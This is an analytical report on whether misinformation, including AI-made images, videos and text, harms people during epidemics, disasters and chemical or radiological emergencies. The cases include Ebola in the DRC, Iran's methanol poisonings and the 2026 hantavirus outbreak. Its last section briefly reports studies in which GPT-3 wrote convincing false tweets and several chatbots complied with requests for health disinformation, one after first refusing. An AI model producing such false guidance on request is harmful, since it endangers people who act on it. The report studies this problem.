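These totals are less certain than the experiments behind them. The researchers predicted the effect of most links without testing them, and assumed that headlines affect people the same way in a Facebook feed as in a survey. They counted links to websites but not videos, photos or text posted directly on Facebook, which may have included much of the cruder material. Their estimate that as many as 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated without the sceptical content is exploratory. But the gap between flagged and unflagged stories is so wide that it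 would probably remain even if there were considerable errors in the details.

### Trust and Ebola in Beni and Butembo

Ebola spreads through contact with the body fluids of people who are ill or have died of it. To stop an outbreak, health workers need families to report symptoms, name the people they have met, and let trained teams bury the dead. In August 2018 the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) declared an outbreak in North Kivu, an eastern province where armed groups had been killing civilians for years. A month later, Vinck, Pham and colleagues surveyed 961 adults in Beni and Butembo, two cities in the province (*Institutional trust and misinformation in the response to the 2018–19 Ebola outbreak*, 2019).

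About a quarter of the people surveyed (25.5%) believed that the outbreak was not real, and 45.9% believed at least one of the false statements in the survey, such as that someone had invented the outbreak to make money. Only 31.9% trusted the local authorities to represent their interests, and fewer trusted the provincial and national ones. People who believed the false statements or had little trust in institutions were less likely to say they would accept a vaccine or go to a formal clinic.

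Of the people who would not accept the Ebola vaccine, 71.5% thought it unsafe and only 12.0% thought it unnecessary, according to The Communication Initiative's *Institutional Trust and Misinformation in the Response to the 2018-19 Ebola Outbreak*. One would expect a person who thinks Ebola is a hoax to call the vaccine unnecessary, but most of the people refusing seem to have been worried about the injection or about whoever was giving it.

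Surveys in the same province that autumn produced different results. *Knowledge and beliefs about Ebola virus in a conflict-affected area* found that 85% of people across North Kivu would take the vaccine, compared with 63.3% in the Beni and Butembo survey. Perhaps people far from the outbreak found it easier to say yes. *Social resistance drives persistent transmission of Ebola virus disease* found that only 12% of 670 people questioned in November denied that the disease existed, while 72% expressed dissatisfaction or mistrust. More than three-quarters of that sample were students, so neither percentage describes the region as a whole, but distrust was much more common than denial.

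When Vinck and Pham later returned to the area, 82% of people in Beni said they would accept vaccination, and new cases there had fallen almost to zero (Medical Xpress, 2019). In Butembo, only 38% said they would accept it, and infection rates were high. Pham thought residents' cooperation had helped Beni, but people may also have become more willing to cooperate because they saw the response working. Two cities are too few to settle the question, and Ebola returned to Beni within months.

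### The methanol poisonings in Iran

The deaths most often cited as proof that false information kills happened in Iran in early 2020. As COVID-19 spread, Iranian hospitals admitted thousands of people who had drunk methanol, an industrial alcohol that can blind or kill. Hassanian-Moghaddam, Zamani and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Double trouble* that false claims about alcohol preventing or curing the disease had "seemingly triggered" the poisonings. The World Health Organization (WHO) later said that coronavirus misinformation put nearly 6,000 people in hospital around the world in early 2020 and may have killed at least 800. Those totals closely match the Iranian ones, so this much-quoted global estimate seems to depend on whether misinformation caused the poisonings in Iran.

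Even the number of deaths is uncertain. Between 23 February and 2 May, Iran's health ministry recorded 5,876 hospital admissions and 534 deaths in hospital. The Legal Medicine Organization, which certifies unnatural deaths, recorded 800 deaths. Its figure includes people who died at home, and hospitals can miss methanol poisoning, so the higher figure is probably more accurate.

The cause of the poisonings is less certain than their number. Hassanian-Moghaddam and colleagues could not tell how many people had been seeking a remedy and how many had been drinking for recreation. Two years later, an overlapping group of researchers examined the records of 795 patients at 13 poison centres (Mahdavi, Zamani and colleagues, 2022, *A cross-sectional multicenter linkage study of hospital admissions and mortality*). They found that 82.1% had been drinking for recreation and 3.1%, or 25 people, had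 been trying to prevent or cure COVID-19. The reason was unknown for another 11.2%. Even if all of those had wanted a remedy, the share would be only about 14%.

Patients may have been embarrassed to admit that they had believed a rumour. But drinking is illegal for most Iranians, so those who said they drank for pleasure were admitting to an offence. The records also leave out Fars, one of the three provinces with the most admissions. A person who drank for pleasure might also have drunk more after hearing the rumour that alcohol killed the virus.

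*COVID-19 and Alcohol Poisoning* offers another explanation. Frightened people bought up hand sanitiser and then ethanol, the alcohol used as a disinfectant, and profiteers sold disguised methanol as ethanol. On this account, many victims held no false belief about COVID-19 and were poisoned because sellers lied about what was in the bottle. The rumour may have added to the demand, but nobody has shown that it caused most of the 800 deaths.

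### The Ebola outbreak of 2026

On 15 May 2026 the DRC declared an outbreak of Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the virus behind the earlier epidemic in North Kivu. Bundibugyo virus has no approved vaccine or specific treatment. WHO declared an international emergency two days later. By then the virus had probably been circulating for weeks, and possibly months, according to allAfrica's *Ebola Epidemic in the DR Congo* (2026).

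The charity ActionAid estimated that nearly one person in three in Ituri, the province where the outbreak began, thought Ebola was not real. allAfrica's *Ebola Outbreak Spreads in DR Congo As Misinformation Hampers Response* (2026) describes others who blamed witchcraft or thought the authorities had invented the disease to attract foreign money. Families withheld information from health workers, who were afraid to visit them. By mid-June, responders had identified only 4,955 of the more than 20,000 people they thought might need monitoring.

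Disbelief sometimes led to violence. In May a crowd burned down a treatment tent in the mining town of Mongbwalu. When four Red Cross volunteers came to bury an Ebola victim in Bunia, the capital of Ituri, people in the crowd insisted that the coffin was empty and told them to open it. The crowd then attacked the volunteers, two of whom had to go to Kinshasa for specialist treatment. China Daily's *Misinformation emerges as major obstacle in DRC Ebola fight* (2026) reports the Bunia attack and quotes a Red Cross spokesperson as saying that people who took the disease for a curse had stayed away from hospitals and infected others. This is among the most direct evidence of harm, although it comes from the people whose work the rumours obstructed.

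The outbreak had 676 confirmed cases by 12 June. WHO had counted 2,124 by 15 July and 5,794, with 2,786 deaths, by 26 August. The latest figures, in WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), are 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths across eight provinces by 2 December. Only the West African epidemic of 2013 to 2016, with more than 28,000 infections, was larger.

Travellers carried the virus to other countries, where it has spread much less. Uganda had 19 cases by mid-June, nearly all in Congolese nationals who had crossed the border, and then went weeks without a new one. Germany treated two Americans, at least one a humanitarian worker evacuated from the DRC. Kenya reported its first imported case on 6 October and confirmed a second, in a relative of the first patient, on 14 October, according to Xinhua's *WHO, Africa CDC urge coordinated action against misinformation undermining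 Ebola response* (2026).

Rumours do not explain all of the violence, and correcting them would not have prevented the killings by armed groups. Africa CDC, the African Union's health agency, counted 31 security incidents in the first six months: 16 assaults on responders, 11 burned or targeted facilities, and four armed attacks. The total includes attacks by angry residents as well as by militias. In November, attackers killed 66 civilians in Cantine-Aloya, North Kivu, including three health workers, and looted and burned three health facilities. Responders lost touch with more than 1,000 people they had been monitoring, and three confirmed patients fled, Xinhua's *Africa CDC warns attacks on health workers hamper Ebola response* (2026) reports. The UN's Ebola coordinator, Julien Harneis, said that one armed group, the Allied Democratic Forces, had recently been killing more people than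 the virus, according to allAfrica's *DR Congo Ebola Outbreak* (2026).

The motive for attacks on health workers is often unknown. On 29 November, young people in Beni chased the vehicles of visiting Ebola workers and then attacked the health centre the workers had just left. Nobody in ABC News' report, *Deaths in Congo’s Ebola outbreak reach 6,000 as health workers endure attacks* (2026), explains what had angered the attackers.

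### Is misinformation a cause or a symptom of distrust?

WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, has called misinformation "almost as dangerous as the virus itself," and WHO says it is hampering the Ebola response in the DRC. Sriram Shamasunder disputed this view of the problem in an essay for The New Humanitarian, a crisis news organisation, republished as allAfrica's *Ebola Outbreak* (2026). He accepts that some of the rumours are plainly false, but argues that people find them plausible because of what has happened to them. Outsiders have taken minerals from eastern Congo for generations, and governments and aid agencies have done little about the malaria, hunger and massacres there. In his view, suspicion is a reasonable response when foreigners then arrive in large numbers to fight a single disease, and more fact-checking will not remove it.

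The two sides agree on more than this suggests. In August, WHO and Africa CDC themselves called for a community-led response, and UNICEF, the UN children's agency, has said that grief and trauma also lie behind the resistance. In practice, the two sides disagree about where to put effort and money first. In its December update, WHO listed insecurity, scarce resources, transport, poor phone coverage, population movement, and community fear and displacement as holding back the response, but did not list misinformation separately.

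Critics of the idea of an infodemic also argue, more broadly, that exposure to false content is usually concentrated in a small group. David Lazer and colleagues found that 1% of the American voters they studied on Twitter during the 2016 election accounted for 80% of the exposure to fake news sources. The flagged links' 0.3% share of views on Facebook fits this pattern.

Surveys can also exaggerate how many people believe or act on false claims, because when the belief or behavior is rare, a few careless respondents can produce most of the positive answers. In May 2020, CDC asked 502 American adults about their cleaning habits, and about 4% said they had drunk or gargled diluted bleach. The psychologist Leib Litman and colleagues later repeated the question and checked whether respondents were paying attention. At least 80% of those who reported swallowing cleaning products had also given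 impossible answers elsewhere or failed basic checks, and most of the rest had apparently ticked the wrong box.

The most serious objection is that distrust may cause people both to believe a rumour and to refuse a vaccine. Suppose that in a town of 1,000 people, half trust the health service, a rumour has no effect on anyone's behaviour, and trust alone determines who refuses a vaccine.

| Group | People | Believe the rumour | Refuse the vaccine |
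|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the health service | 500 | 10% | 20% |
| Distrust the health service | 500 | 50% | 60% |

Of the 300 people who believe the rumour, 160 (53%) refuse, compared with 240 (34%) of the 700 who do not believe it. Correcting the rumour would not change any of these decisions, but a survey would find that believers were much more likely to refuse, and a newspaper might conclude that the rumour was causing deaths. Researchers can partly address this problem by comparing people who report similar levels of trust, but a few survey questions measure trust only roughly.

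Other Ebola research partly supports this objection. *Are socio-demographic and economic characteristics good predictors of misinformation during an epidemic?* found that trust in the government was the most important predictor of who was misinformed in Liberia. Lack of schooling does not fully explain false beliefs, since highly educated people and political leaders also described Ebola as a plot in interviews across the DRC for *Local perspectives on Ebola during its tenth outbreak in DR Congo*.

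Misinformation cannot be only a symptom of distrust, because false posts lowered people's intentions to get vaccinated in the British and American vaccine trial. The trial assigned people at random to see false or factual posts, so the two groups should have been equally distrustful beforehand. The finding that exposure to misinformation is concentrated comes mostly from American social media and may not hold in eastern Congo, where 88.8% of people in the Beni and Butembo survey had heard about Ebola from friends and family and 82.4% from community radio.

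A small average effect can also matter more in an outbreak than in a vaccination campaign. One infected person who hides from health workers can start a new chain of cases, so a rumour may do considerable damage even if very few people believe it.

Rumours also direct distrust at particular targets. Some people interviewed in Liberia for *Contextualizing Risk Perception and Trust in the Community-Based Response to Ebola* described a belief that ambulance crews and treatment units used chlorine to poison patients. People there had many reasons to be suspicious of officials, but general distrust would not by itself lead a family to fear disinfectant. The crowd in Bunia may also have had old grievances, but the story about the empty coffin made people demand that the volunteers open it.

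Distrust is probably the main influence on how many people resist, while false claims probably add to their number and affect what they resist. There is strong evidence that false claims change people's intentions slightly, but much weaker evidence that they have caused large numbers of deaths. The Iranian case should be the clearest example of such deaths, but it is one of the more doubtful.

### From an epidemic to a release lasting hours

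Nobody has run a trial like the vaccine one during a gas leak, so applying these findings to a chemical or radiological release requires some guesswork. The effect of false information should still depend on its reach multiplied by its persuasiveness, but it would have much less time to reach people. The Facebook links collected their views over three months, while in Toledo less than six hours passed between the evacuation order and the order to shelter. A false post from an unknown account might not reach many residents in that time, but a misleading headline from a local television station could.

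The size of the effect on each person would probably be different in a chemical emergency. By 2021 many Americans had firm opinions about vaccines, so a headline could shift them only a little. Few people in Toledo can have had an opinion about glycidyl methacrylate. A false instruction about it might therefore persuade far more than six people in a hundred. But sirens, a strong smell and the neighbours' behaviour might influence people more than anything they see on a phone.

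In an outbreak, false information mostly harms people other than those who act on it, but after a gas release it would mostly endanger the people who act on it and the children they take with them. Someone who walks into a chlorine cloud may also have no chance to reconsider, whereas a parent who puts off a vaccination can still agree to it a month later.

The methanol poisonings may be the closest parallel, because they involved a frightened public, a shortage and a product that few buyers could test. A rush for iodine tablets after a reactor accident would give dishonest sellers a similar opportunity, even if buyers believed nothing false about radiation.

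Distrust would also matter in a release, but the methods that have reduced it in the DRC are slow. The Red Cross there has introduced transparent body bags so that relatives can see the face of the person they are burying, and some communities now phone to ask for its burial teams. A fire crew asking people to undress and wash beside a leaking tank has a few minutes to persuade them, so it must rely on whatever trust people already had in the fire service.

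## How much AI-made false content has appeared in real emergencies?

AI-made images and videos now appear in many emergencies that attract international attention, but they have usually been a small part of the false information. A few have reached huge audiences. There are very few known cases of anyone acting on one, and the clearest concerns a railway bridge rather than a chemical, biological or radiological hazard.

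### The hantavirus outbreak on the MV Hondius

The May 2026 outbreak of Andes virus on the MV Hondius, a cruise ship sailing from Argentina to Cape Verde, allows the best comparison between AI-made falsehoods and ordinary ones. It was a real biological emergency, fact-checkers in many countries followed it, and by then anyone could use a good video generator. People usually catch hantaviruses from rodents, but Andes virus can also spread between people in prolonged close contact. By 22 June there had been 13 cases and three deaths, and health workers had traced more than 600 contacts in 32 countries and territories, according to *Differentiated Contact Tracing for Emerging Zoonotic Hantavirus and Ebolavirus Infections*. Contacts had to watch for symptoms for up to 42 days, and nearly everyone else needed to do nothing.

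One widely copied video showed rats jumping out of a truck, with a caption suggesting that someone was releasing infected animals into cities. MEAWW's *Is video of rats jumping from truck to spread Hantavirus real?* reports that Hive Moderation, a detection tool, attributed the video to Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator. Detection tools make mistakes, but the rats were also about as big as the truck's wheels, which suggests the video was fake. Alethea, a company that monitors online disinformation, found a TikTok video built around an AI-generated world map that showed dozens of outbreak clusters when there were still fewer than ten cases.

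Other false items were made without AI. On 7 May, a user of the social network Threads posted part of a WHO press briefing with a caption saying WHO had confirmed 149 new cases. Thai PBS Verify's *Distorted WHO briefing falsely claims 149 Hantavirus infections* calls the video manipulated, but its own checks found that the pictures and sound were genuine. Only the caption was false. In the clip, Tedros says more cases are possible because the virus can take six weeks to cause symptoms, then says the risk to the public is low.

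Four days later the same account posted footage of masked doctors and nurses with a supposed hantavirus patient. *Video That Shows Doctors And Nurses In Masks And Protective Gear* (Tereszcuk, 2026) traced it to an Italian hospital treating a COVID-19 patient in 2020. Dozens of accounts on Facebook and X posted an identical sentence saying that WHO had described the virus as "spreading very fast across the world," according to The Journal's *The WHO has not said hantavirus is 'spreading very fast'*. Black Dot Research's *Do these videos show actors faking the Hantavirus outbreak?* (2026) examined a video of a man smoking among body bags, which people shared as proof that actors were playing the dead. The footage seems to come from the set of a Russian music video, and people had made the same claim about it during COVID-19.

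| Item | How it was made | Reported reach |
|---|---|---|
| "149 new cases" | Genuine WHO footage with a false caption | More than 32,000 shares and 70,000 reactions |
| "Spreading very fast across the world" | Copied text | Thousands of shares |
| Man smoking among body bags | Old footage | More than 220,000 views |
| Rats leaving a truck | Probably Sora 2 | Posts on Facebook, Instagram and Reddit, with no overall count |
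| World map with dozens of clusters | AI-generated | No overall count |

The figures show that a false claim could spread widely without AI. Writing a false caption takes less time than making a video, and the WHO logo and the director-general's own face had already made the clip look official. The figures do not prove that AI-made items spread less, because shares and views are different measures and nobody added up the views of the rat video.

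AI-made content and other misleading content produced much the same false beliefs. While an AI-generated map was circulating on TikTok, people were sharing another map, made without AI, as evidence that hantavirus was sweeping across Europe. Euronews' *Fact check* (2026) explains that its creator had meant it to track news coverage.

Most of the stories were older than the hantavirus outbreak. Scientific American's *The hantavirus outbreak is reviving some of the worst COVID conspiracies* describes familiar claims about vaccines and about ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug some people had promoted as a COVID-19 cure. Such claims drew millions of views on X, TikTok and other platforms, according to The New York Times' *The Hantavirus Outbreak Is Resurrecting Covid-Era Misinformation Tactics* (2026). Experts told the newspaper that AI had made it easier for influencers to spread false messages.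 AI very likely made the messages easier to produce, but it is less clear that it brought them more viewers.

Fact-checkers did not report anyone changing their behavior because of these items. But nobody seems to have counted unnecessary tests, ivermectin purchases or contacts who ignored their monitoring, so some people may have changed their behavior without anyone noticing.

Some of the AI-made images came from news outlets. On 12 May an Italian outlet reported that a contact of a patient was in isolation at Luigi Sacco Hospital in Milan. It illustrated the story with a picture of a laboratory report bearing the hospital's name and a negative result, and disclosed that the picture was AI-made. Colaneri, Baratelli and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated medical realism and hantavirus misinformation*, found three more AI-made pictures in Italian news articles that week, none with a disclosure.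 They showed positive tests, airport screening and hospital teams. Several of the researchers work at the hospital and could see that the supposed report lacked patient details and used odd terminology, flaws that most readers could not spot.

Colaneri and colleagues worry that such pictures might lead people to expect a hantavirus test on request, but they give no evidence that anyone asked for one. The Milan picture also did not misstate the news, since the man had tested negative. But when a newspaper prints an invented hospital document, readers have a harder time using that newspaper to check documents they find elsewhere.

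### AI-made content in the 2026 Ebola outbreak

AI was even less prominent in the early days of the much deadlier Ebola outbreak in the DRC. Insecurity Insight's analysts read all 2,607 public posts they had collected from the country between 18 and 24 May and reported no AI-made items (*There is no Ebola in the Congo*, 2026), though they were not searching for AI specifically and could not see closed groups. They found the familiar claim that officials had invented the disease for money, and a new claim that the United States had invented it to keep Congolese fans away from the football World Cup.

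During that week, protesters in Rwampara, in Ituri, set fire to six isolation tents. Hospital staff had refused to hand over the body of a local footballer who had died of Ebola, and his parents insisted that he had died of typhoid. Six patients fled, including three confirmed cases, and responders later found all six. Concerns about burial seem to have motivated the attack, yet they rarely appeared on social media. The communication minister made one of the false statements about the attack, posting that no patient had fled, and later corrected it.

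Much of the Ebola denial came from people speaking for themselves. The Standard reported that a woman who said she was in the DRC told viewers, "There is no Ebola here," in a video that received more than 41,000 likes on X. Nehring and Sittig, in *The Playbook of Health Disinformation and the Ebola Outbreak*, describe miners who blamed a ghost coffin, a story that spread by word of mouth and in WhatsApp groups. They also found American influencers, supplement sellers and AI-supported conspiracy channels posting about Ebola on the day WHO declared an emergency, but none of those posts attracted many views. In a sample of about 30,000 X posts about the outbreak, health authorities and established news media dominated the discussion in the DRC and Uganda.

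The clearest AI-made item was a TikTok video in which Jane Ruth Aceng, Uganda's former health minister, appeared to announce that all schools would close because of Ebola. JamiiCheck analysed it with Hive Moderation and concluded in *FALSE Dr. Ruth Aceng announces school lockdown* that it was a deepfake with AI-generated speech. Aceng had already left the post, and a health official told the public that schools would stay open. Parents who believed the video would have kept their children at home, but there is no report of how many did.

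Similarly, a TikTok video in February had falsely claimed to show Aceng announcing an outbreak of Nipah virus and a coming lockdown. allAfrica's fact-check, *Viral Video Claiming Ugandan Health Minister Announced Nipah Virus in Kasese* (2026), does not establish whether AI was involved, though this would not have mattered to a parent deciding whether to send a child to school.

In Kenya, several posts claimed to show Ebola patients arriving from the United States, but the photograph dated from 2018, according to allAfrica's *No, Photo Does Not Show Ebola Patients Arriving in Kenya From U.S* (2026). Kenyans were already arguing about isolation centres and an alleged agreement with Washington, according to WHO Regional Office for Africa's *AIRA Infodemic Trends Report 16–31 May 2026* (2026). People who already suspected such a deal accepted the old photograph.

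### Attacks and disasters since 2023

The best-known early case was a picture of black smoke beside a building that resembled the Pentagon, which spread on Twitter on the morning of 22 May 2023. One of the accounts that posted it imitated the news company Bloomberg and had a paid verification badge. An Indian television channel reported the explosion as news. The local fire department denied that there had been an explosion about half an hour later. Share prices dipped by a fraction of a percent and recovered within minutes, so some traders or their software evidently reacted. Nobody is known to have fled or sought shelter.

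A hoax ten years earlier moved the market more. In April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press, a news agency, and posted one sentence about explosions at the White House. The main US share index fell by almost 1% before recovering. The post had no picture, but traders trusted the account it came from.

Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, found that the three most viewed fake videos of the conflict had together received more than 100 million views. Many of the AI-made clips it examined were boasts about Iran's weapons or showed damage in Israel that never happened. The IAEA reported no increase in radiation outside the nuclear sites. A convincing fake video of a radiation leak could have frightened many people if it had reached an audience that size, but there is no known case of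 people sheltering or taking iodine because of an AI-made video.

Natural disasters have produced many more examples:

- After an earthquake in Tibet in January 2025, Chinese social media users shared a picture of a small boy under rubble. The boy had six fingers on one hand, and the picture's creator had posted it as AI-made work weeks before the earthquake.
- In February 2025 a strong earthquake struck the Caribbean near Honduras. People shared a video of a tsunami that had not happened, although the watermark of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, was visible in the corner. Annie Lab (2025) found the same clip elsewhere with captions placing it in Indonesia and California.
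- Several fake television reports in the Philippines in October 2025 announced a "preventive lockdown" against a flu outbreak, which the health department denied, according to VERA Files' *AI videos spreading FAKE lockdown announcement, NO flu outbreak in PH* (2025). The following month, Filipinos shared an AI-made clip of a child and a puppy stranded on a roof by floods, VERA Files' *Viral video of stranded child, puppy amid flooding AI-generated* reports.
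- Floods hit Nepal on 26 August 2026. The same day an X user posted a video of water destroying a village street, which a detection tool rated as 97.2% likely to be AI-made, according to Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026). Lead Stories also checked a clip of a collapsing bridge, which a tool rated at 100%.

Nobody is known to have evacuated, stayed at home or gone to the wrong place because of any of these. Most of the disaster clips gave viewers nothing to act on. They showed distant viewers a more dramatic version of something that had happened or might have. But people who believed the fake lockdown reports might have missed work or rushed to buy food.

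Well-documented AI fakes about a real chemical fire or leak are hard to find. This may be partly because fact-checkers mostly cover stories that interest a national audience, and a leak in one industrial district rarely does.

An AI-made image disrupted trains in Lancaster, in northern England, after a small earthquake late on 3 December 2025. About an hour after the earthquake, Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway tracks, learned of a picture on social media that showed serious damage to a railway bridge in the city. Network Rail stopped trains while staff inspected the bridge, which was undamaged. The line reopened about an hour and a half later, and 32 trains were delayed. A BBC journalist put the picture through an AI chatbot, which pointed to signs of manipulation.

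Something similar had happened about a week earlier in Onagawa, Japan, where officials warned residents about a bear because of an AI-made photograph. In both places, an organisation responsible for safety acted first and checked afterwards. This was sensible, because a late train does much less harm than a derailment.

### How large is the AI-made share?

The most regular count comes from the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded network. Each month it asks its members how many fact-checks they published and on what subjects. EDMO's *Hantavirus Disinformation Rekindles COVID and Vaccines Conspiracy Theories* (2026) reports that 32 organisations published 1,558 fact-checks in May 2026, of which 175 (11%) concerned content created or altered with AI.

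The share has moved up and down. NewsMeter's *OSINT Pulse* (2025) reports that it was 210 out of 1,722, or 12%, in October 2025. This was a record at the time, according to the title of EDMO's *AI-Generated Disinformation Hits a New Record in October as Information Integrity Crumbles* (2025). OpenAI had released Sora 2 on 30 September. The share had risen to about 14% by April 2026, then fell by three percentage points in May. The longer-term growth is clearer. Meta said that AI-made content made up less than 1% of the political and social misinformation its fact-checkers rated during the major elections of 2024. Meta's figure covers different subjects and places from the later ones, but a gap of that size probably reflects a real increase.

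These shares cover only what fact-checkers chose to check. Suppose that 1,000 false posts are circulating and 50 of them (5%) are AI-made. If fact-checkers examine 20% of the AI-made posts, because they are striking, and 10% of the others, they will publish 10 fact-checks about AI-made posts and 95 about the rest. AI will then account for 9.5% of their output, almost twice its true share. Fact-checks could also understate AI's share. Fact-checkers can often tell that a picture is AI-made but can seldom tell that AI wrote a sentence, so they may count posts such as the identical ones about WHO as ordinary text even if AI wrote them.

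A share of articles also doesn't measure audience size, since one fact-check may cover a clip that a few hundred people saw and another a claim that reached millions. EDMO's members separately named the four false stories that had circulated most widely in the EU in May. One was the claim that the hantavirus outbreak was staged, which people could spread with an AI-made video, an old clip or words alone.

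### Who makes this content, and why?

Money is a common motive. X pays some users whose posts attract many views, but only if they have a premium account. The Journal found at least a dozen premium accounts among those that had posted the false WHO statement about hantavirus. These accounts were eligible for payment, but that does not prove that they were paid or that they posted for money. EDMO's *Hantavirus-related disinformation, a new menace for bodies and minds?* (2026) blames such payment systems for rewarding engaging posts whether or not they are true.

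Chinese police reported in 2024 that a company in Nanchang had used AI software to write between 4,000 and 7,000 articles on its busiest days, and had earned more than 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) a day from the traffic. One article reported an explosion in Xi'an that had not happened. The company had no evident interest in frightening people there. It produced so many articles that it could profit even if hardly anyone read most of them.

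Other people spread false information to make money. Nehring and Sittig cite an estimate by the Global Disinformation Index, a research group, that one person spreading false health claims in German could earn up to 15,000 euros a month from advertising, donations, commissions and sales. During the hantavirus outbreak, a physician in the United States promoted ivermectin as a treatment while selling it online. The methanol sellers in Iran exploited a similar fear without using AI.

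After the earthquakes in Turkey and Syria in February 2023, some fraudsters also exploited sympathy by using an AI-made picture of a firefighter holding a child to ask for donations in cryptocurrency. Such appeals divert money from relief but do not send anyone into danger, while fake doctors who sell treatments can do more direct harm.

Pranks and carelessness are hard to distinguish from malice. Nobody has publicly explained why someone made the Lancaster picture, and its maker may not have expected the railway to see it. The tsunami clip came from a TikTok account that regularly posted AI-made disasters. Its maker may have meant it as entertainment, and other people then falsely claimed it showed the Caribbean. Many fakes are made by one person and lied about by another, so punishing or persuading the maker would not always prevent the deception.

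States have the most resources for producing false content. Nehring and Sittig found that a pro-Russian campaign called Operation Matryoshka circulated fake front pages of Western newspapers reporting a widespread hantavirus outbreak in France. Other posts claimed that the virus came from Ukraine. Nehring and Sittig judged that Russian outlets were paying less attention to Ebola in May and were mostly publicising Russian aid.

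### Russian campaigns that did not need AI

Russia's most successful claims about biological and nuclear dangers relied on older methods. In the 1980s the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, spread the story that the United States had created HIV as a weapon. In March 2022, soon after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia's defence ministry accused the United States of funding biological weapons research in Ukrainian laboratories. The laboratories existed, and the United States had openly paid to make some of them safer. Russian officials displayed genuine documents about this work and misrepresented them.

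The UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council that the UN knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine. When Russia asked the council for an investigation that November, only China voted with it, three members voted against and ten abstained. By then the story had spread far beyond Russia, including to American commentators who distrusted their own government. A realistic fake video of a secret laboratory might have convinced a few more people, but the real buildings and funding were probably more useful to Moscow.

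A radiation scare in May 2023 also started from genuine material. After a Russian strike on an ammunition depot in western Ukraine, Nikolai Patrushev, then secretary of Russia's Security Council, claimed that a radioactive cloud was drifting towards western Europe. People who repeated the claim shared real readings from a monitoring station in Lublin, Poland. The readings showed a small rise in bismuth, which forms naturally from radon gas and often increases when rain washes it out of the air. Poland's nuclear regulator said there was no danger, and no evacuation followed. The public would find it difficult to check a false explanation of real readings, and a tool that looks for AI-made images would not flag them.

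Russia and Ukraine have repeatedly accused each other of shelling the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in southern Ukraine, which Russian forces seized in March 2022. In early July 2023, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Russian troops had put objects resembling explosives on the roofs of reactor buildings, while a Russian official said that Ukraine was about to attack the plant. No attack came. In August, IAEA inspectors reached the roofs of two reactor buildings and found no explosives, although they had earlier seen mines elsewhere on the site.

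In August 2022, Ukrainian authorities handed out iodine tablets to residents near the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in case of an accident, and the EU sent more than five million. This was a reasonable precaution for a plant on a front line, so it does not show that false claims changed anyone's behaviour. But conditions there would suit a false report of a leak, because residents already had tablets, expected an accident, and had heard the Ukrainian and Russian governments contradict each other for years.

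### Are fears about AI-made misinformation overblown?

In *Misinformation reloaded?*, published by the Harvard Kennedy School in 2023, Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that fears about generative AI's effect on misinformation are overblown. They examined the worries that it would produce more misinformation, make it more convincing and tailor it to each reader. They did not think a lack of false content had been limiting misinformation. The internet already offers far more than anyone reads, and the people who consume most of it tend to seek it out because it suits their politics or their distrust of institutions. Producing more therefore need not increase how much people see.

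They also doubted that better fakes would matter much. Image-editing software had been available for decades, yet most people who wanted to mislead still reused old photographs with new captions because that worked well enough. The difficult part of using tailored messages is getting them to the right people, and tailoring tends to make them only slightly more persuasive.

Much of what happened in 2026 supports this argument. The claim of 149 hantavirus cases spread through a false caption on genuine footage, and people who suspected that Kenya was importing Ebola patients accepted an old photograph as evidence. The American posts about Ebola were easy to produce, but few people read them. The Columbian Chemicals hoax had failed in the same way in 2014. Even in the record month of October 2025, almost nine in ten of the fact-checks EDMO counted did not concern AI.

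Other evidence fits the sceptics' argument less well. The fake videos of the war between Israel and Iran drew a very large audience, which suggests that people wanted dramatic footage that cameras had not recorded. AI can produce such footage for any event within minutes, whereas someone looking for an old clip has to find one that fits. Most people still get much of their news from established outlets, as the sceptics also point out, but these outlets printed the Italian hospital pictures, and a television channel broadcast the fake Pentagon explosion.

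The evidence for the sceptical argument comes largely from elections and everyday news in the United States and Europe. Voters have months to decide, hold firm opinions and hear from both sides, whereas people near a gas leak have little time, no settled view and an urgent need for information that officials do not yet have. If low demand limits misinformation, that limit is much weaker in an emergency, because nearly everyone nearby is searching for news.

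The usual corrections also come too late. Lead Stories published its check of the Nepalese street video the day after the video appeared, and its check of the bridge clip a day later. That is fast for a fact-checker, but in Toledo a correction that took a day would have reached residents after they had made the decisions that mattered.

Living nearby gives people some protection from false claims about an emergency. They can check some claims for themselves, as people near the Columbian Chemicals plant could, and a stranger's post about a small town may never reach anyone who lives there. Anyone hoping to mislead a whole town still has difficulty reaching its residents, and AI does little to make that easier.

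The Lancaster case suggests that a fake may not need to mislead a whole town. The bridge picture only had to reach a few people whose job was to stop the trains if a bridge might be unsafe. It didn't need political appeal or millions of views. Someone skilled with image-editing software could have made the same picture, but probably not many people would have bothered within about an hour of a midnight tremor. Railway staff settled the matter by looking at the bridge, but a fire chief who received a convincing video of a leaking tank would have to send a crew with gas detectors, and decide before the crew reported back whether to tell the neighbourhood to leave.

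## How reliable and how persuasive is safety guidance written by AI?

False advice can do harm without images. A written message telling people to open their windows during a gas leak could do more harm than a fake video of the leak, and readers cannot tell from the wording whether a person or AI wrote it.

AI can produce false guidance in two ways. Someone may ask a large language model (software that learns from huge amounts of text and writes replies to requests) for false advice and spread it, or a worried person may ask a chatbot for help and get a wrong answer. Researchers have mostly tested both with everyday health topics, so the results need some adjustment before they can be applied to emergencies.

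### Asking a model for false advice

Language models could write believable falsehoods before most people had heard of such models. *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans* (Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani, 2023) compared tweets by real Twitter users with tweets by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and found that participants could not tell them apart. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, the 697 participants recognised false tweets slightly more often when a person had written them, scoring 0.92 for people's tweets and 0.89 for GPT-3's. The participants knew they were supposed to judge whether the tweets were true, and people reading a warning at home may be less careful.

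Companies have since trained their chatbots to refuse such requests, with mixed results. In 2023 Bradley Menz and colleagues asked several chatbots for health disinformation. According to *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, Claude 2 always declined, while ChatGPT, Google's chatbot and Meta's Llama 2 complied. Microsoft's Copilot refused at first but complied when the researchers tried again 12 weeks later.

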